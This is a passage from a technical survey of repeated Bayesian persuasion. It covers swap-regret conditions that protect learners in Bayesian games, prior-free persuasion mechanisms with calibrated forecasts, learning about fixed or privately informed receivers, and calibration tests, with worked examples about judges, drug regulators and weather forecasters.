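Auctions have a special structure, and copying may not be enough in other games. Mansour and colleagues wanted a condition that protects the learner in every Bayesian game, so they treat her whole *plan*, a rule that gives an action for every type, as a single choice. The buyer in the example has four plans: always take the item, never take it, take it only if her value is 1/2, or take it only if her value is 1/4.

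*Polytope swap regret* is how much more she would have earned by replacing each plan, wherever she used it, with the best substitute. There is one complication. Suppose she takes the item with probability 1/2 at both values. She could be mixing "always" and "never", or mixing the two plans that depend on her value, and her behavior would be the same. The definition picks the interpretation that gives her the least regret:

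$$\min_{\rho^1,\dots,\rho^T}\ \max_{d}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V_t\big(d(\rho^t)\big)-V_t(\rho^t)\Big).$$

Here $\rho^t$ is a mixture of plans that reproduces her behavior in round $t$, $d$ replaces each plan with another, and $V_t$ is her expected payoff in that round, averaged over her types. (The name comes from geometry. Her possible strategies form a polytope, a many-sided solid, and the plans are its corners.)

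In the first version of the auction, the buyer always takes the item for 800 rounds and then takes it only if her value is 1/2. If she replaced the second plan with "never", she would avoid paying 1 for an item worth 1/2 in 200 rounds and gain 100. Her polytope swap regret is 100, which equals the seller's gain from the exploit. Ordinary swap regret misses this because her two plans differ only at the other value. When her value is 1/2 she takes the item in every round, so a replacement rule can't treat late rounds differently from early ones.

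Low polytope swap regret restores the cap on the optimizer's payoff. If we group the rounds by the receiver's plan, the optimizer's average strategy within each group is one it could have committed to, because a plan doesn't depend on her type. If she has almost no regret, each plan is close to a best response to its group's average strategy, so the optimizer earns little more than $U^*$.

The problem is that $N$ actions and $C$ types give $N^C$ plans. A judge with three possible verdicts and ten types has 59,049. Mansour and colleagues run an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm that treats each plan as an action. With this algorithm, ignoring constant factors, the judge would need about 6.5 billion rounds to get her regret down to 0.01 per round, compared with about 33,000 if she had no private information.

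They conjecture that no algorithm avoids this exponential growth. They also propose an algorithm that needs less computation and lets each type copy any other, but it must solve a system of quadratic equations every round, and they have no provably fast way to do that. They prove a weaker cap for it and don't know whether an optimizer can earn more than $U^*$ against it. A weaker measure, *linear swap regret*, allows only replacements that act linearly on her strategy. Every learner with high linear swap regret is exploitable in some game, but a learner with none can be exploitable too. In their example, the optimizer earns 0.7575 per round against such a learner, when $U^*$ is 0.74.

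### A cheaper condition

Mansour and colleagues left open whether low polytope swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Rubinstein and Zhao (2024) proved that it is necessary in Bayesian games. However, the optimizer may have far more actions in the game where it exploits the learner than in the game where the learner had high regret. If the numbers of actions and types are fixed, some learners have high polytope swap regret and still can't be exploited.

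*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* therefore introduces a less demanding measure, *profile swap regret*. It depends only on the average outcome, meaning how the two sides' choices were paired over the whole game, and not on the order of the rounds. One divides this outcome into parts in which both sides play a fixed strategy, then adds up how much the learner would gain by best responding in each part. Profile swap regret is the smallest such total over all divisions. Keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to hold every optimizer to $U^*$ in the long run.

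Low profile swap regret also takes much less computation to achieve. The paper gives an algorithm that keeps total profile swap regret to order $\sqrt T$, with a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The algorithm avoids exponential running time because it doesn't have to track every plan. With three verdicts and ten types, 30 probabilities are enough to describe the judge's strategy. A learner can therefore guarantee that her profile swap regret is low, even though computing it from a record of play is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games.

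This guarantee applies to a learner who sees the optimizer's strategy after each round. If she sees only what each of her strategies would have earned, polytope swap regret is again the right condition. A receiver in the persuasion model never sees the signaling scheme, so she can't simply run the more efficient algorithm.

Several learners facing one optimizer have a related problem even without private types. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimizer may gain from changing its strategy over time even if every learner has no swap regret. The learners randomize independently within each round, but their actions can still be correlated over time, for example when two learners both alternate between the same two actions. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the learners jointly if they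 all follow the agreed procedure, but these algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no learner gains by deviating alone) in every round. Collina and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of computing equilibria, no efficient algorithms can give both this joint protection and low regret in all games.

### A judge with a private standard of proof

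The auction exploit also works in the courtroom. Suppose that in a random half of cases the judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely, and in the other half only if it is at least 80% likely. The prosecutor can't tell which standard she is using.

A committed prosecutor does best by meeting the stricter standard. Out of every 100 defendants, he sends "g" for all 30 who are guilty and for an average of 7.5 who are innocent. The judge convicts all of these defendants under either standard, so $U^*=0.375$.

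Now suppose the receiver learns from experience and keeps a separate record for each standard. She convicts on "g" if the share of guilty defendants in the relevant record is high enough. In the first 4,000 cases, the prosecutor sends "g" only for guilty defendants, and in the last 3,000 the prosecutor sends it for every defendant.

| Her standard | First 4,000 cases | Last 3,000 cases | Convictions |
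|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | convicts 600 | convicts all 1,500 | 2,100 |
| 80% | convicts 600 | convicts 240, then acquits | 840 |

The prosecutor wins 2,940 of 7,000 cases, or 0.42 per case. The judge has no swap regret under either standard, yet under the 50% standard she would have reached 504 more correct verdicts by copying what she did under the 80% standard. Without private information, low regret on each signal would have been enough to protect a judge with two actions, but it isn't enough here. Low regret under each standard separately still limits the prosecutor to 0.4875 per case, the average of the 0.6 and 0.375 he could earn if he knew which standard applied.

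Private evidence also changes how strong the prosecutor's signal must be. Suppose the judge alone hears from an alibi witness, who comes forward for 10% of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones. She wants to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not, given everything she knows. If a witness appears, the signal alone must make guilt 80% likely before she convicts. If no witness appears, 40% is enough. Unlike the private standard, the witness is also evidence about guilt, so the prosecutor's gain must be calculated separately. $U^*$ is now 0.54. If he sends "g" only for guilty defendants in the first 5,000 of 14,000 cases, and for everyone after that, he earns 0.564. The extra convictions come from cases with a witness, which the committed prosecutor never wins.

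These calculations show that the cap can fail in persuasion, but the published theorems discussed here about private information concern auctions and Bayesian games. Lin and Chen cite those theorems to show where their cap stops applying.

Their argument does suggest a remedy. For each signal, the judge could choose a plan before looking at her private information, such as "convict unless there is an alibi witness", and keep her swap regret low over plans instead of verdicts. The sender in the imagined single round can then send the plan along with the signal, because the plan doesn't depend on anything the sender can't see. Following the plan is nearly optimal for the judge, so the sender's long-run average can't exceed $U^*$. With two verdicts and one possible witness, the judge has only four plans to compare on each signal, but with ten possible witnesses she has $2^{1024}$, because there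 are 1,024 combinations of witnesses who might appear.

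## What if neither side knows the prior, or the world keeps changing?

In the games so far, nature draws every state from the same prior, and the sender knows that prior. A company that submits new drugs to a regulator may not have one, since next year's drugs may be better or worse than last year's. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) studies persuasion without a prior. The states can arrive in any order, including the worst order for the sender, and both sides have to learn from past states.

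In their example, the drug company designs a clinical trial for each drug. The trial is a signaling scheme that recommends approval or rejection with probabilities that depend on the drug's quality. The regulator sees the design and the recommendation, then approves or rejects the drug. She gets a payoff of 1 for approving a good drug or rejecting a bad one, and the company gets 1 for every approval. Afterwards both learn whether the drug was good, even if she rejected it.

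If both sides knew that a third of the drugs were good, this would be the prosecutor's problem with a slightly higher prior. The best trial would recommend every good drug and half the bad ones, so the regulator would approve 2/3 of all drugs.

Unlike Lin and Chen's receiver, the regulator sees the scheme in every round. She therefore knows what "approve" means and has to learn only how good the drugs tend to be. The company also can't change the meaning of a signal without her noticing.

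### Policy regret

The persuasion value $U^*$ depends on the prior, so the company needs another benchmark. Camara and colleagues use the best fixed trial in hindsight, which is the single trial that would have earned the company the most if used for every drug.

To find out what another trial would have earned, one has to work out how the regulator would have reacted to it. Suppose the company recommends every drug, and the regulator, who has seen that most drugs are bad, rejects them all. If we hold her decisions fixed, no other trial would have earned the company anything, so it has no ordinary regret. But with the best trial she would have approved 2/3 of the drugs. *Policy regret* takes this change in her behavior into account:

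$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(U^t(\pi,\rho^t_\pi)-U^t(\pi^t,\rho^t)\Big).$$

Here $U^t$ is the sender's expected payoff given the state in round $t$, $\pi^t$ is the scheme it used, and $\rho^t$ is the receiver's response, a rule that assigns an action to each signal. The rule $\rho^t_\pi$ is the response she would have had in round $t$ if the sender had used scheme $\pi$ from the start.

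No sender can keep its policy regret low against every possible receiver, because a receiver might punish it forever for its first choice. Assuming that the receiver has no regret, or even no swap regret, isn't enough. Suppose 490 of 1,000 drugs are good, and the regulator's guesses about their quality happen to be perfect. The analysis has to allow for such luck because the sequence can be anything. She has no regret whether she ignores her guesses or uses them. But if she ignores them, the best trial gets 980 drugs approved, while if she uses them, she approves only the 490 good ones.

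Now suppose that whether she uses her guesses depends on both the company's first trial and the quality of the first drug. She divides the possible trials into two groups. After a trial from one group, she uses her guesses if the first drug is bad, and after a trial from the other, she uses them if it is good. Whichever trial the company starts with, one of the two possible first drugs will make it lose about half of its approvals and regret not having started with a trial from the other group. Choosing the first trial at random doesn't solve the problem, because one of the two possible first drugs still leads her to use her guesses at least half of the time.

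### Counterfactual internal regret

This regulator behaves oddly because she has useful information and ignores it for no good reason. Camara and colleagues rule this out with a stricter measure, *counterfactual internal regret*. It compares her payoff with what she could have earned by using everything that her behavior shows she can tell apart, including her behavior under schemes the sender didn't use. Let

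$$I^t=\big(\pi^t,\ \rho^t,\ (\rho^t_\pi)_\pi\big)$$

list the scheme in round $t$, her response to it, and the responses she would have given if the sender had always used one of the alternatives. If $V^t$ is her expected payoff given the state in round $t$, her counterfactual internal regret is

$$\max_h\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V^t\big(\pi^t,h(I^t)\big)-V^t(\pi^t,\rho^t)\Big),$$

where the rule $h$ chooses a response for each possible list.

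In the example, the regulator would have approved exactly the good drugs after certain trials, so her responses to those trials reveal the quality of every drug. When she ignores this knowledge, she gets 510 decisions right instead of 1,000, so her counterfactual internal regret is 0.49 per drug.

Low regret of this kind is still a weaker assumption than the standard model's. It only has to hold for the states that occur, under the sender's own schemes and under each fixed alternative. A receiver who applies Bayes' rule satisfies it if her beliefs are well calibrated.

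### Forecast the state, then persuade

The company's method has three steps for each drug.

1. It forecasts the drug's quality, using only the quality of past drugs. The forecasts must be calibrated, so that about 40% of the drugs given a 40% chance of being good turn out to be good.
2. It treats the forecast as if it were a prior that both sides knew.
3. It picks the trial that earns the most when the regulator chooses the $\bar\varepsilon$-approximate best response that is worst for the company. With a forecast of 1/3 and $\bar\varepsilon=0.01$, this trial recommends all of the good drugs and about 38% of the bad ones, instead of 50%. It guarantees the company 0.51 per drug.

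Blum and Mansour's no-swap-regret algorithm can produce the forecasts. The company chooses forecasts from a grid and scores each one with a rule that rewards accuracy, $2q(\omega)-\sum_{\omega'}q(\omega')^2$, where $q$ is the forecast and $\omega$ the true state. If half the drugs it gave a 40% chance of being good turned out to be good, forecasting 50% for them instead would have raised its score by 0.02 per drug. Low swap regret means that such changes would have gained little overall, so the forecasts are nearly calibrated.

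The regulator can meet her side of the requirement just as simply. Camara and colleagues show that if the company publishes its forecasts and she best responds to them, her counterfactual internal regret vanishes at a rate limited by the company's forecasting error.

### What the guarantee depends on

If the regulator knows no more than the company, its policy regret per round is at most

$$O(\bar\varepsilon)+O(\tilde\varepsilon)+\frac{1}{\bar\varepsilon}\big(O(\varepsilon)+\text{forecast error}\big).$$

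The first term is what the company loses by preparing for her mistakes. Camara and colleagues assume that this loss is proportional to $\bar\varepsilon$ and say this holds in the prosecutor's game. But they let the receiver randomize, and the earlier calculation of the judge's margin then gives a loss of order $\sqrt{\bar\varepsilon}$. A version of their theorem in an appendix doesn't need this assumption. The second term measures how much better she does than the best fixed response to each scheme, which would be a sign of extra information. In the last term, $\varepsilon$ is her counterfactual internal regret. If she loses $x$ more from her mistakes than the company prepared for, the company loses at most an extra $x/\bar\varepsilon$, so a larger $\bar\varepsilon$ makes the company less sensitive to her mistakes and to its own forecasting errors.

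The forecast error shrinks very slowly. The scoring rule penalizes the square of the error, so small errors barely lower the score. A grid of forecasts also needs many more points when there are more states. With the grid that Camara and colleagues recommend, halving their bound on the error takes about 4,000 times as many rounds with two states, and about 18 trillion times as many with ten.

Calibration also doesn't ensure that the company notices when the world changes. Suppose 100 of the first 600 drugs are good, and 300 of the next 600 are. A company that always forecasts 1/3 is calibrated over the whole period. It recommends 350 drugs in the first half, of which 100 are good, and 450 in the second half, of which 300 are good. A regulator who notices the improvement rejects every drug in the first half and approves the 450 recommended drugs in the second. If the company had recommended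 every drug throughout, she would have approved all 600 in the second half, so its policy regret is 150 approvals. A company that tracked the change as well as she does could have gotten 800 approvals by recommending 200 drugs in the first half and all 600 in the second.

The bound allows this because this regulator knows more than the company does. Her ordinary regret is −0.125 per drug, so the term $\tilde\varepsilon$ is large.

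### Information that is worthless to the receiver

A regulator's extra information can hurt the company even if it doesn't help her make more correct decisions. Suppose 100 of 300 drugs are good, and the company leaves a margin by recommending the good drugs and 80 bad ones. The regulator can recognize 20 of the good drugs herself. She approves those 20 and rejects the other 160 recommended drugs, half of which are good. She makes 220 correct decisions, the same number as if she had approved all 180 recommended drugs, but the company loses 160 approvals.

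Camara and colleagues exclude such cases with an "alignment" condition, which requires, roughly, that information of little use to the receiver can't do the sender much harm. They say the prosecutor's game satisfies it. But the drug example has the same payoffs, and the harm there remains large even if the company's margin is tiny, because the receiver then needs to recognize only a few good drugs to become indifferent about the rest.

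When the regulator may know more than the company, they propose choosing the trial that does best under the worst information, for the company, that she could have. In the drug example, that trial reveals everything. It recommends only good drugs, so nothing she knows could give her a reason to reject one. If it recommended any bad drugs, her information could lower approvals, as in the example with 20 recognized drugs. But full disclosure wins approval for only 1/3 of the drugs instead of 2/3, and this loss remains however long the game lasts.

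### A less demanding mechanism

*Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) keeps the framework but makes it more practical. The sender's forecasts no longer have to be fully calibrated, only correct on average within certain groups of rounds, such as those in which the forecast leads the sender to choose the same scheme and expect the same response. With 100 possible schemes and four possible responses, there are at most 1,200 such groups, however many states there are. Full calibration on a grid that gives each of ten states a probability in steps of 0.1 has to hold at each of 92,378 points. The bound on the sender's policy regret now grows linearly with the number of states instead of exponentially.

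In each round, the sender discloses its scheme and recommends the response that would be best for the receiver if the forecast were right. Collina and colleagues also replace the assumptions about the receiver with two others.

- She has low swap regret within each group of rounds that share a scheme and a recommendation.
- She has "no secret information", which means that within each group her actions are almost uncorrelated with the state, as far as either side's payoff is concerned.

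Both assumptions have to hold for the schemes the sender actually uses and for each fixed alternative. A receiver who follows every recommendation satisfies them if the forecasts are good, but she doesn't have to follow every recommendation. The regulator who recognizes 20 good drugs violates the second assumption, because she approves recommended drugs more often when they are good. Collina and colleagues prove that low swap regret alone is not enough, even in a simple game about contracts.

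The alignment condition is also unnecessary when the sender can find a *stable* scheme. A scheme is $(\beta,\gamma)$-stable for a given forecast if every response other than the recommended one either lowers the receiver's payoff by at least $\beta$ or lowers the sender's by at most $\gamma$. The prosecutor's classic scheme isn't stable, because it leaves the judge indifferent on "g". Sending "g" for 20 innocent defendants instead of 30 gives the judge a margin of 0.1 in favor of convicting and makes the scheme $(0.1,0)$-stable.

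As with the judge's margin, a larger $\beta$ means the sender gives up more payoff but loses less to the receiver's regret and, here, to forecasting errors. Collina and colleagues show how to find nearly optimal stable schemes for persuasion with two states and for *linear contracts*, where an employer pays a worker a fixed share of the value produced. For contracts, the employer only needs to raise the share slightly, until the worker is no longer close to indifferent. In some other games, no stable scheme comes close to the best payoff, and Collina and colleagues' guarantee still requires the alignment condition.

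### Learning about a receiver who doesn't change

A sender's task is much easier if the receiver already knows how to respond and follows a fixed rule, because the sender then only has to discover the rule. With the biased receiver that Pan and colleagues study, the sender has to find the weight she puts on the prior.

In one of their examples, the prior is 0.25 and the receiver acts only if her belief reaches 0.6. If she puts a weight of 0.3 on the prior, the signal must raise the correct posterior to 0.75, and the sender earns 1/3 per round. A sender who thinks the weight is 0.4 raises the posterior further than necessary and earns 0.3, while one who thinks it is 0.2 doesn't raise it far enough and earns nothing.

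The sender could find the weight by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. This takes about 20 tests in a million rounds, but the receiver may not act in many of them, and each of those loses the sender much more than a safe test. Pan and colleagues instead start from the safe end of the range and move toward the other end in small steps until the receiver stops acting. They then search the last step in the same way, squaring the step size. When the range is 1/16 wide, for example, the next steps are 1/256, so the sender needs at most 16 tests. Each safe test loses only an amount of order 1/16, and at most one test goes too far, so the total loss in each phase is bounded. The range shrinks so fast that six phases are enough for a million rounds, which is where the $\log\log T$ rate comes from.

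A receiver who has another source of information is harder to learn about. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) gives the example of customers who read a review site that the seller can't see. In the paper's model, the sender knows the prior and both sides' payoffs, but not what the outside signals reveal. The receiver has two actions and correctly combines the sender's information with the outside signals.

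In the earlier courtroom example, an alibi witness comes forward for 10% of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones, but the prosecutor doesn't know about the witness. Under their method, he gradually raises the share of guilty defendants among those with the signal "g" and records how often the judge convicts the guilty and the innocent.

- Below a share of 40%, she acquits everyone.
- At 40%, she starts to convict 90% of the guilty and 60% of the innocent.
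- At 80%, she starts to convict the remaining 10% and 40% as well.

He learns from the two jumps that there are two possible outside signals and how likely each is in either state. He can then choose the best scheme for a judge who has this information. With many states, Vurankaya and Topcu vary the posterior along a single line, so the sender looks for a few jumps instead of mapping every region of beliefs. The number of tests stays manageable, although computing the final scheme can take exponential time. They assume that the sender knows how many outside signals are possible and that no region of beliefs is too small to find.

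Without the outside source, the sender can learn faster even when it knows neither the prior nor the receiver's payoffs. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the receiver still knows the prior and best responds exactly. The sender finds the exact points at which the receiver switches from one action to another. It doesn't need to estimate the prior and her payoffs separately, because her choice depends only on their product.

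The table compares the rates, leaving out logarithmic factors in the last three rows. Because the benchmarks differ, the table shows how fast each sender learns but not the size of its payoff.

| What the sender must learn | Total shortfall over $T$ rounds | Rounds needed to halve the average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The weight a biased receiver puts on the prior | $\log\log T$ | about 2 times as many |
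| The prior and the receiver's payoffs | $T^{1/2}$ | 4 times as many |
| The receiver's outside signals | $T^{3/4}$ | 16 times as many |
| An arbitrary sequence of states (linear contracts, receiver also learning) | $T^{7/8}$ | 256 times as many |

### When both sides adapt

In the prior-free models of Camara and colleagues and of Collina and colleagues, both sides learn, but only from the states. The sender ignores the receiver's past actions, a restriction both groups chose deliberately. If the sender reacted to her actions, a sensible receiver might reject a good drug now to get a more informative trial later. She would build up regret by doing so, and it would no longer be reasonable to expect her regret to be low.

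The methods for learning about a fixed receiver react to her actions, so a receiver who anticipates this can mislead them. Suppose the prosecutor uses Pan and colleagues' method on an unbiased judge. She pretends to put a weight of 0.6 on the prior, and convicts on "g" only if at least 80% of the defendants with that signal are guilty. The prosecutor settles on a scheme that, in every 100 cases, sends "g" for the 30 guilty defendants and 7.5 innocent ones. He earns 0.375 instead of 0.6, and she gets 92.5 verdicts right instead of 70. She acquits against her better judgment only when he tests a lower share, which happens about six times in a million cases. Her regret per case is therefore close to zero, and a regret bound would not reveal the pretense.

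Camara and colleagues leave open how to model a receiver when the sender reacts to her behavior. They expect that a sender facing a better-informed receiver could improve on their guarantee by using her behavior to learn how good her information is, but she might then hide what she knows. In some settings the sender can't avoid reacting. For example, if nobody finds out whether a rejected drug was good, what the company can learn about its drugs depends on which ones the regulator approves.

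## What if the receiver checks the sender's track record instead?

The learners in the earlier sections ignore what a signal claims and learn from what happened after it. A receiver can also take the sender's claims literally and keep checking whether they have been accurate. Someone who hears that the chance of rain is 70% only has to check that it rained on about 70% of the days with that forecast, rather than learn from experience what to do when she hears "70%".

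Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study a sender whose receiver checks its track record. In each round, the sender announces a probability for every state, the receiver acts, and both then see the state. The sender has made no commitments, and the receiver doesn't know what produces the states or how the sender chooses its forecasts. The sender knows each state's probability in the current round but, unlike Lin and Chen's sender, doesn't know which state will occur. These probabilities can depend on the past, as they do for weather.

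### The calibration test

After $T$ rounds, the receiver sorts the rounds by forecast. Let $N_T[f]$ be the number of rounds with forecast $f$, and let $\bar\omega_T[f]$ be how often each state occurred in them. The sender passes the test if

$$\sum_f \frac{N_T[f]}{T}\,\big\|\bar\omega_T[f]-f\big\|\le\varepsilon_T.$$

The left side is the average distance between the forecasts and the observed frequencies, and $\varepsilon_T$ is the error margin the receiver tolerates. While the sender passes, the receiver believes its forecast and takes her best action given that forecast, breaking ties in the sender's favor. When the sender fails, she stops following its forecasts, and it loses $c$ in every round until its record recovers. For example, an investor might buy nothing while an analyst's record is bad, so that the analyst earns no commission.

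In Jain and Perchet's main example, each day's weather is the same as the previous day's with probability 0.8. A truthful forecaster therefore announces an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one, making each forecast about half the time. Jain and Perchet compare three forecasters over ten days.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
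| Weather | rain | dry | dry | dry | dry | dry | rain | rain | rain | rain |
| Truthful | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Blurred | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Extreme | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

It rained on four of the truthful forecaster's five 80% days and on one of its five 20% days. The blurred forecaster's record is just as accurate, with rain on three of five 60% days and two of five 40% days. Both pass with a margin of 0.1. The extreme forecaster was wrong once at 100% and once at 0%. Its error is about 0.28, so it fails.

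The margin has to shrink over time, or the sender could exaggerate a little forever, but it can't shrink too fast. After one day, even a truthful forecaster who said 80% fails with a margin of 0.1, because it has rained on either all or none of the 80% days. Jain and Perchet prove that suitable margins exist for every process whose long-run frequencies settle down. However, the margins depend on how quickly the frequencies settle, which a receiver who knows nothing about the process can't work out.

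### Blurring the truth without changing its average

Suppose the forecaster also rents out umbrellas, and the receiver rents one whenever she thinks the chance of rain is at least 60%. If the forecasts are truthful, she rents one on 50 of every 100 days.

The forecaster can do better by announcing 60% on all 50 of the days when the true chance is 80%, and on 25 of the 50 days when it is 20%. It rains on 40 days in the first group and 5 in the second, for a total of 45 out of 75, which is exactly 60%. On the remaining 25 days the forecaster announces 20%, which is also accurate. The receiver now rents on 75 days.

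No forecaster who passes the test can beat this in the long run. On the days with a given forecast, the frequency of rain settles at the average of the true chances on those days. The test requires that average to match the forecast, so every forecast lies between 20% and 80%, and all of them together average 50%. If a share $q$ of the forecasts is 60% or higher, then

$$0.5\ge 0.6q+0.2(1-q),$$

and $q$ is at most 0.75.

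Jain and Perchet show that this holds generally. In the long run, the forecasts that pass are exactly those a sender can produce by merging truthful forecasts and announcing the average of each merged group. The result is called a *mean-preserving contraction* of the truthful forecasts. The sender can make its forecasts less informative than truthful forecasts, but not more extreme.

This is Bayes plausibility again, with the true chance of rain as the state. The sender therefore has the same options as one who commits to a signaling scheme, and Jain and Perchet prove that it can earn at most the persuasion value. The prosecutor's classic scheme also passes the test. If he announces a 50% chance of guilt instead of "g" and 0% instead of "i", both figures are correct, and he earns his 0.6 per case from a judge who checks his record, without any commitment.

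The receiver gains nothing from the blurred forecasts. Suppose renting an umbrella earns her 0.4 on a rainy day, after the rental fee, and loses her 0.6 on a dry one. Truthful forecasts would earn her 0.1 per day. With the blurred ones she earns 0, the same as if she never rented an umbrella.

A sender may also blur its forecasts for other reasons. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that wants a reputation for precision but also wants users to spend time on its site, and they stay longer when a forecast leaves them unsure. The true chance that the market is in its good state is either 5% or 95%. For some strengths of the two motives, the platform's best forecasts are 15% and 85%. It announces 15% on eight ninths of the 5% days and one ninth of the 95% days, and 85% on the other days.

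### Failing on purpose

The punishment must be severe enough that the sender prefers to pass the receiver's check. Her record includes the forecasts the sender made while she was ignoring it. A sender whose payoff depends on the state could use those rounds to repair its record and save the states it likes for rounds in which she trusts it. Jain and Perchet show that the gain from doing this is at most proportional to the share of failed rounds, so a large enough loss per failed round makes it not worthwhile.

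In the umbrella example, their condition requires a penalty of more than 3.4 rentals for each failed day. A much smaller penalty would work, because the forecaster earns the same from a rental whether or not it rains. Whenever the forecaster passes the check, at most about 75% of its forecasts so far can have been 60% or higher, so it can have rented out umbrellas on at most about 75% of days. Losing its customer until its record recovers is therefore enough punishment. But ignoring the forecaster doesn't punish it if the customer would rent an umbrella without a forecast, as she would if she needed only a 40% chance of rain.

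### Trusting forecasts and following totals

A receiver who trusts calibrated forecasts has no regret. It rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, and she takes the best action for a 60% chance, so no other fixed action would have earned her more on those days. She also has no swap regret, because she always takes the same action after the same forecast. She doesn't need the special learning algorithm that other receivers need for this protection, because the sender has to keep its forecasts calibrated.

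A mean-based receiver doesn't have this protection. Jain and Perchet prove this with the same weather and a game with four actions.

| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's payoff, dry | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Sender's payoff, rain | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Receiver's payoff, dry | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Receiver's payoff, rain | 0 | 3 | 7 | 8 |

The sender would like $a_2$ when it rains and $a_3$ when it is dry. But $a_2$ is best for the receiver only when the chance of rain is between 25% and 50%, and $a_3$ only when it is between 50% and 75%. If the receiver tests the sender's record, the sender can earn at most 2 per round, which it can get by either telling the truth or revealing nothing.

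Against a mean-based receiver, the sender uses two forecasts, "low" and "high", and swaps their meanings halfway through, as in Lin and Chen's exploit. In the first half, the sender says "low" on days with a 20% chance of rain, and the receiver takes $a_1$. In the second half, the sender says "low" on days with an 80% chance. One eleventh of the way through the second half, the share of all "low" days with rain passes 25%. She takes $a_2$ from then on, which earns the sender 3.2 per round. The same happens in reverse with "high". The sender averages 28/11 per round, or about 2.55.

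The mean-based receiver earns 5 per round, the same as she would without forecasts, while truthful forecasts would have earned her 6.4. A receiver who tests the sender's record might also earn 5, since revealing nothing is one of the sender's best options against her, but the sender has no reason to prefer it to telling the truth. The testing receiver would also catch the swap early. If "low" stands for 20% and "high" for 80%, the calibration error reaches 0.07 by the time the mean-based receiver first changes her action, so a testing receiver who tolerates less error than that would already have stopped trusting the sender.

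### Forecasters who know nothing

A good record doesn't show that the forecaster knows anything. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that someone with no knowledge of a process can produce forecasts calibrated to within any chosen error, whatever the process does. The drug company that forecasts quality from past drugs uses a method of this kind. Jain and Perchet ask how much such a sender can earn, ignoring small errors from rounding its forecasts.

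Suppose it rains on 70% of days, and the receiver still wants an umbrella at 60%. If the weather follows a fixed rule of the kind in the example, the ignorant forecaster can guarantee itself a rental every day, the same as it would get by announcing 70% every day. If an adversary chooses the weather, the guarantee falls to about 25% of days. The adversary can make it rain every day for a quarter of the time and on just under 60% of days for the rest. The overall frequency is still about 70%, but a forecaster that stays calibrated throughout has to announce less than 60% in the drier periods.

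In the original example, where it rains half the time, the ignorant forecaster isn't guaranteed any rentals, while the informed one gets 75%. Jain and Perchet treat this gap as a benchmark for what information is worth to the sender. The gap probably overstates the long-run value, since a forecaster who suspected that today's weather depends on yesterday's could estimate the 80% and 20% from past days and then merge them.

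### A budget for miscalibration

Real records are never perfectly accurate, so a receiver has to tolerate some error. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out how a sender would use that tolerance. The sender may choose any forecasts for which the average gap between the announced and the true probability stays within a budget $\varepsilon$, and the receiver believes all of them.

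In their solution for two actions, the umbrella forecaster gets rentals on a share $0.75+2.5\varepsilon$ of days, for a budget $\varepsilon$ of up to 0.1. The forecaster gains the extra rentals by announcing 60% on more of the days when the true chance of rain is 20%.

| Budget | Days with a 60% forecast, per 100 | Rain on those days | Receiver's payoff per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 60% | 0 |
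| 0.02 | 80 | 57.5% | −2 |
| 0.05 | 87.5 | 54.3% | −5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 50% | −10 |

The receiver loses exactly the budget, and the forecaster gains two and a half times as much. Small exaggerations are hard to detect. With a budget of 0.02, the receiver has to notice that it rained on 57.5% of days instead of 60%. If the days were independent, that gap would reach two standard errors only after about 1,500 such forecasts, which would take more than five years.

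Jain and Perchet's shrinking margins leave a temporary budget of this kind. After 10,000 rounds, the margin in their proof is still at least 0.1, which corresponds to 0.07 in Feng and Tang's measure. A forecaster who used all of it could have rented out umbrellas on about 93% of days by then. After a million rounds, the figure is about 81%.

The forecaster exaggerates only its 60% forecasts and leaves the 20% ones accurate. Feng and Tang prove more generally that if a sender's payoff depends only on the forecast and the action it leads to, at least one optimal set of forecasts is too high at the top of the range, too low at the bottom, and accurate in between. They note that neural networks often show the same pattern of errors and suggest that their result may help explain it. However, the result assumes a sender who is trying to influence someone, and they acknowledge that their simplified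 payoffs may not capture the loss functions used in training.

A larger budget can even help the receiver. In an example by Feng and Tang, an event has a probability of about 10% in a quarter of cases, 85% in half and 100% in the remaining quarter. The sender wants the receiver to take an action that she takes only when the forecast is 90% or above. Without a budget, the sender merges the 85% and 100% cases into an accurate forecast of 90%, and she earns 0. With a budget of 0.05, it can announce 90% for the 85% cases alone and practically 0% for the 10% cases. It then announces 100% only when the event is certain, and knowing this is so valuable to her that she earns about 2.2 per case. With a budget only slightly above 0.05, the sender also announces 100% for some of the 85% cases, and her losses are unlimited.

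### A price instead of a budget

In *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021), the sender may exaggerate as much as it likes but incurs a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of miscalibration, for example through damage to its reputation. The receiver understands the sender's incentives and doesn't automatically believe its forecasts, and both sides play an equilibrium.

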